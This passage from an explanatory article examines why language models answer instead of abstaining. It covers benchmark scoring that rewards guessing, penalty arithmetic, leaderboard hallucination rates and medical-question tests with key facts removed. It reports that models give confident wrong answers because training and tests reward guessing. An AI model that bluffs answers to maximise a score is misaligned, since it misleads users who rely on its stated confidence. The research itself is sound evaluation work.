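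Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards reduce abstention. Reasoning training often uses mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, so it rewards definite answers and includes few problems that lack one. In a separate series of models, abstention also fell after the training stage that used such rewards.

Reasoning models did best in the test by Bedi and colleagues, which seems to contradict this result. In that test, though, a model could reach "None of the other answers" by ruling out the other options, a kind of problem that reasoning training prepares it for. In AbstentionBench, nothing prompts the model to check whether the question can be answered. The 24% figure also comes from only two pairs of models, which are old by the standards of late 2026, and relies on an automatic judge that was correct on about 88% of a human-labelled sample. Instructions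 describing when to abstain helped models both with and without reasoning training.

### How scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models give confident false answers partly because most tests reward guessing. Suppose a question has four options, and a correct answer earns 1 point. If wrong answers cost nothing, the average score for a blind guess is

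0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25

while "I don't know" earns 0. If each wrong answer costs a third of a point, the average becomes

0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × (1/3) = 0

and guessing is no better than abstaining. In general, if the model's answer has probability p of being right and an error costs c points, answering is worthwhile only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). This is Chow's rule expressed in exam points. To make models answer only above a confidence of t, the penalty should be t / (1 − t), which is 1 point for 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

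Two hypothetical models each answer 700 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly without guessing. On the other 300, one model abstains and the other picks options at random.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1/3 | Score, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 700 | 0 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Guesses | 775 | 225 | 775 | 700 | 550 |

Without a penalty for errors, the guessing model scores higher even though it gives 225 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They propose adding penalties to these existing tests and stating the required confidence in each question's instructions, because a few separate tests of honesty won't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

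The argument fits AbstentionBench better than it fits the altered exam questions, where "none" is the correct answer and would earn full marks. It also doesn't follow that a model will become more cautious if the instructions mention a penalty. When Kim and Jung varied the penalty from half a point to two points, GPT-5-mini's error rate on questions it had reliably solved stayed at about 13%. However, a correct answer earned 4 points in their main test. With that reward, even a two-point penalty makes answering worthwhile above a confidence of

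2 / (4 + 2) = 33%

so a model that was wrongly 60% sure would be right to answer under all three penalties. Kim and Jung also cite a study called RiskEval, in which models often failed to abstain even when the penalty was high.

At least one prominent test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), now subtracts points for wrong answers but not for abstaining. It has 6,000 factual questions. In the first results from Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company behind it, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one on difficult questions. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of only 4%, meaning that it nearly always abstained when it didn't know an answer.

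Models can therefore learn to abstain on factual questions, but the most accurate ones don't necessarily do so. In earlier results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly and scored 43. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered 24% of the questions incorrectly and abstained on 9%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate in those results, at 1%. A model can also get a low rate by rarely answering, so the hallucination rate means little without the accuracy.

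### What counts as unfamiliar, and what counts as confidence

Researchers who show letters to a digit classifier know the letters are out-of-distribution because they know what was in the training set. But language models learn from enormous collections of text that developers often don't disclose, so outsiders usually can't check whether a question is unfamiliar to the model. Afrasyab points out that MedQA is public and that models may have seen its questions during training. If so, replacing one option makes a familiar question unfamiliar, and part of the fall that Bedi and colleagues measured may occur because models can no longer rely on memorised answers.

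Confidence is also harder to define for a language model. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the letters A to D in a multiple-choice question. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart showing that these probabilities were well calibrated for GPT-4 after its initial training on text, but less so after later training with rewards. If a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of each letter also depends on that text. After "so the answer must be C", C is almost certain to come next, however doubtful the earlier steps were. Outsiders can't always see these probabilities. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their study because the company doesn't release the models' token probabilities.

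Users can ask a model how sure it is, but a reply such as "90%" is generated text, and nothing in how the model generates it guarantees that the number is well calibrated. Developers have to check its calibration, just as they do for a softmax score.

### Would asking the patient help?

Unlike a fixed-class model, a language model can respond with a question about a missing fact, but it first has to detect that something is missing. Machcha and colleagues deleted key facts from medical exam questions and, separately, added an option to abstain. Adding the option generally raised the models' uncertainty much more than deleting the facts did. Afrasyab deleted the whole patient description from MedQA questions and offered the option "There is not enough information to answer this question". The four models still picked a medical answer on 9% to 22% of these questions.

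Afrasyab also tested ordinary conversations about health, deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 of them. A good reply would mention the gap, express doubt or ask a question. When judged by models from the other three companies, 8% of Claude Opus 4.8's replies were overconfident, compared with 21% for Grok 4.3, 30% for GPT-5.5 and 33% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 judged only 14% of its own replies overconfident.

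The real rates may be higher, because the AI judges were fairly lenient. They approved 66% to 84% of a sample of 50 replies, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. On the other hand, 14 of the 33 shortened messages that Afrasyab checked could still be answered without a question. One message broke off in the middle of a word, and Gemini pointed this out, guessed the rest and answered. The judge counted that reply as overconfident, though Afrasyab says a clinician might accept it.

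None of these experiments gave a model the missing fact after it asked and then checked whether its diagnosis improved, so whether asking reduces errors is still untested here. Asking could help a great deal in some cases, as a blood sugar reading would for the 47.5-year-old in the patient model. But the patient has to know the reading, and the model has to ask for it rather than for something irrelevant. A useful trial would compare the number of wrong diagnoses with and without follow-up questions, and count the questions patients answered for no benefit.
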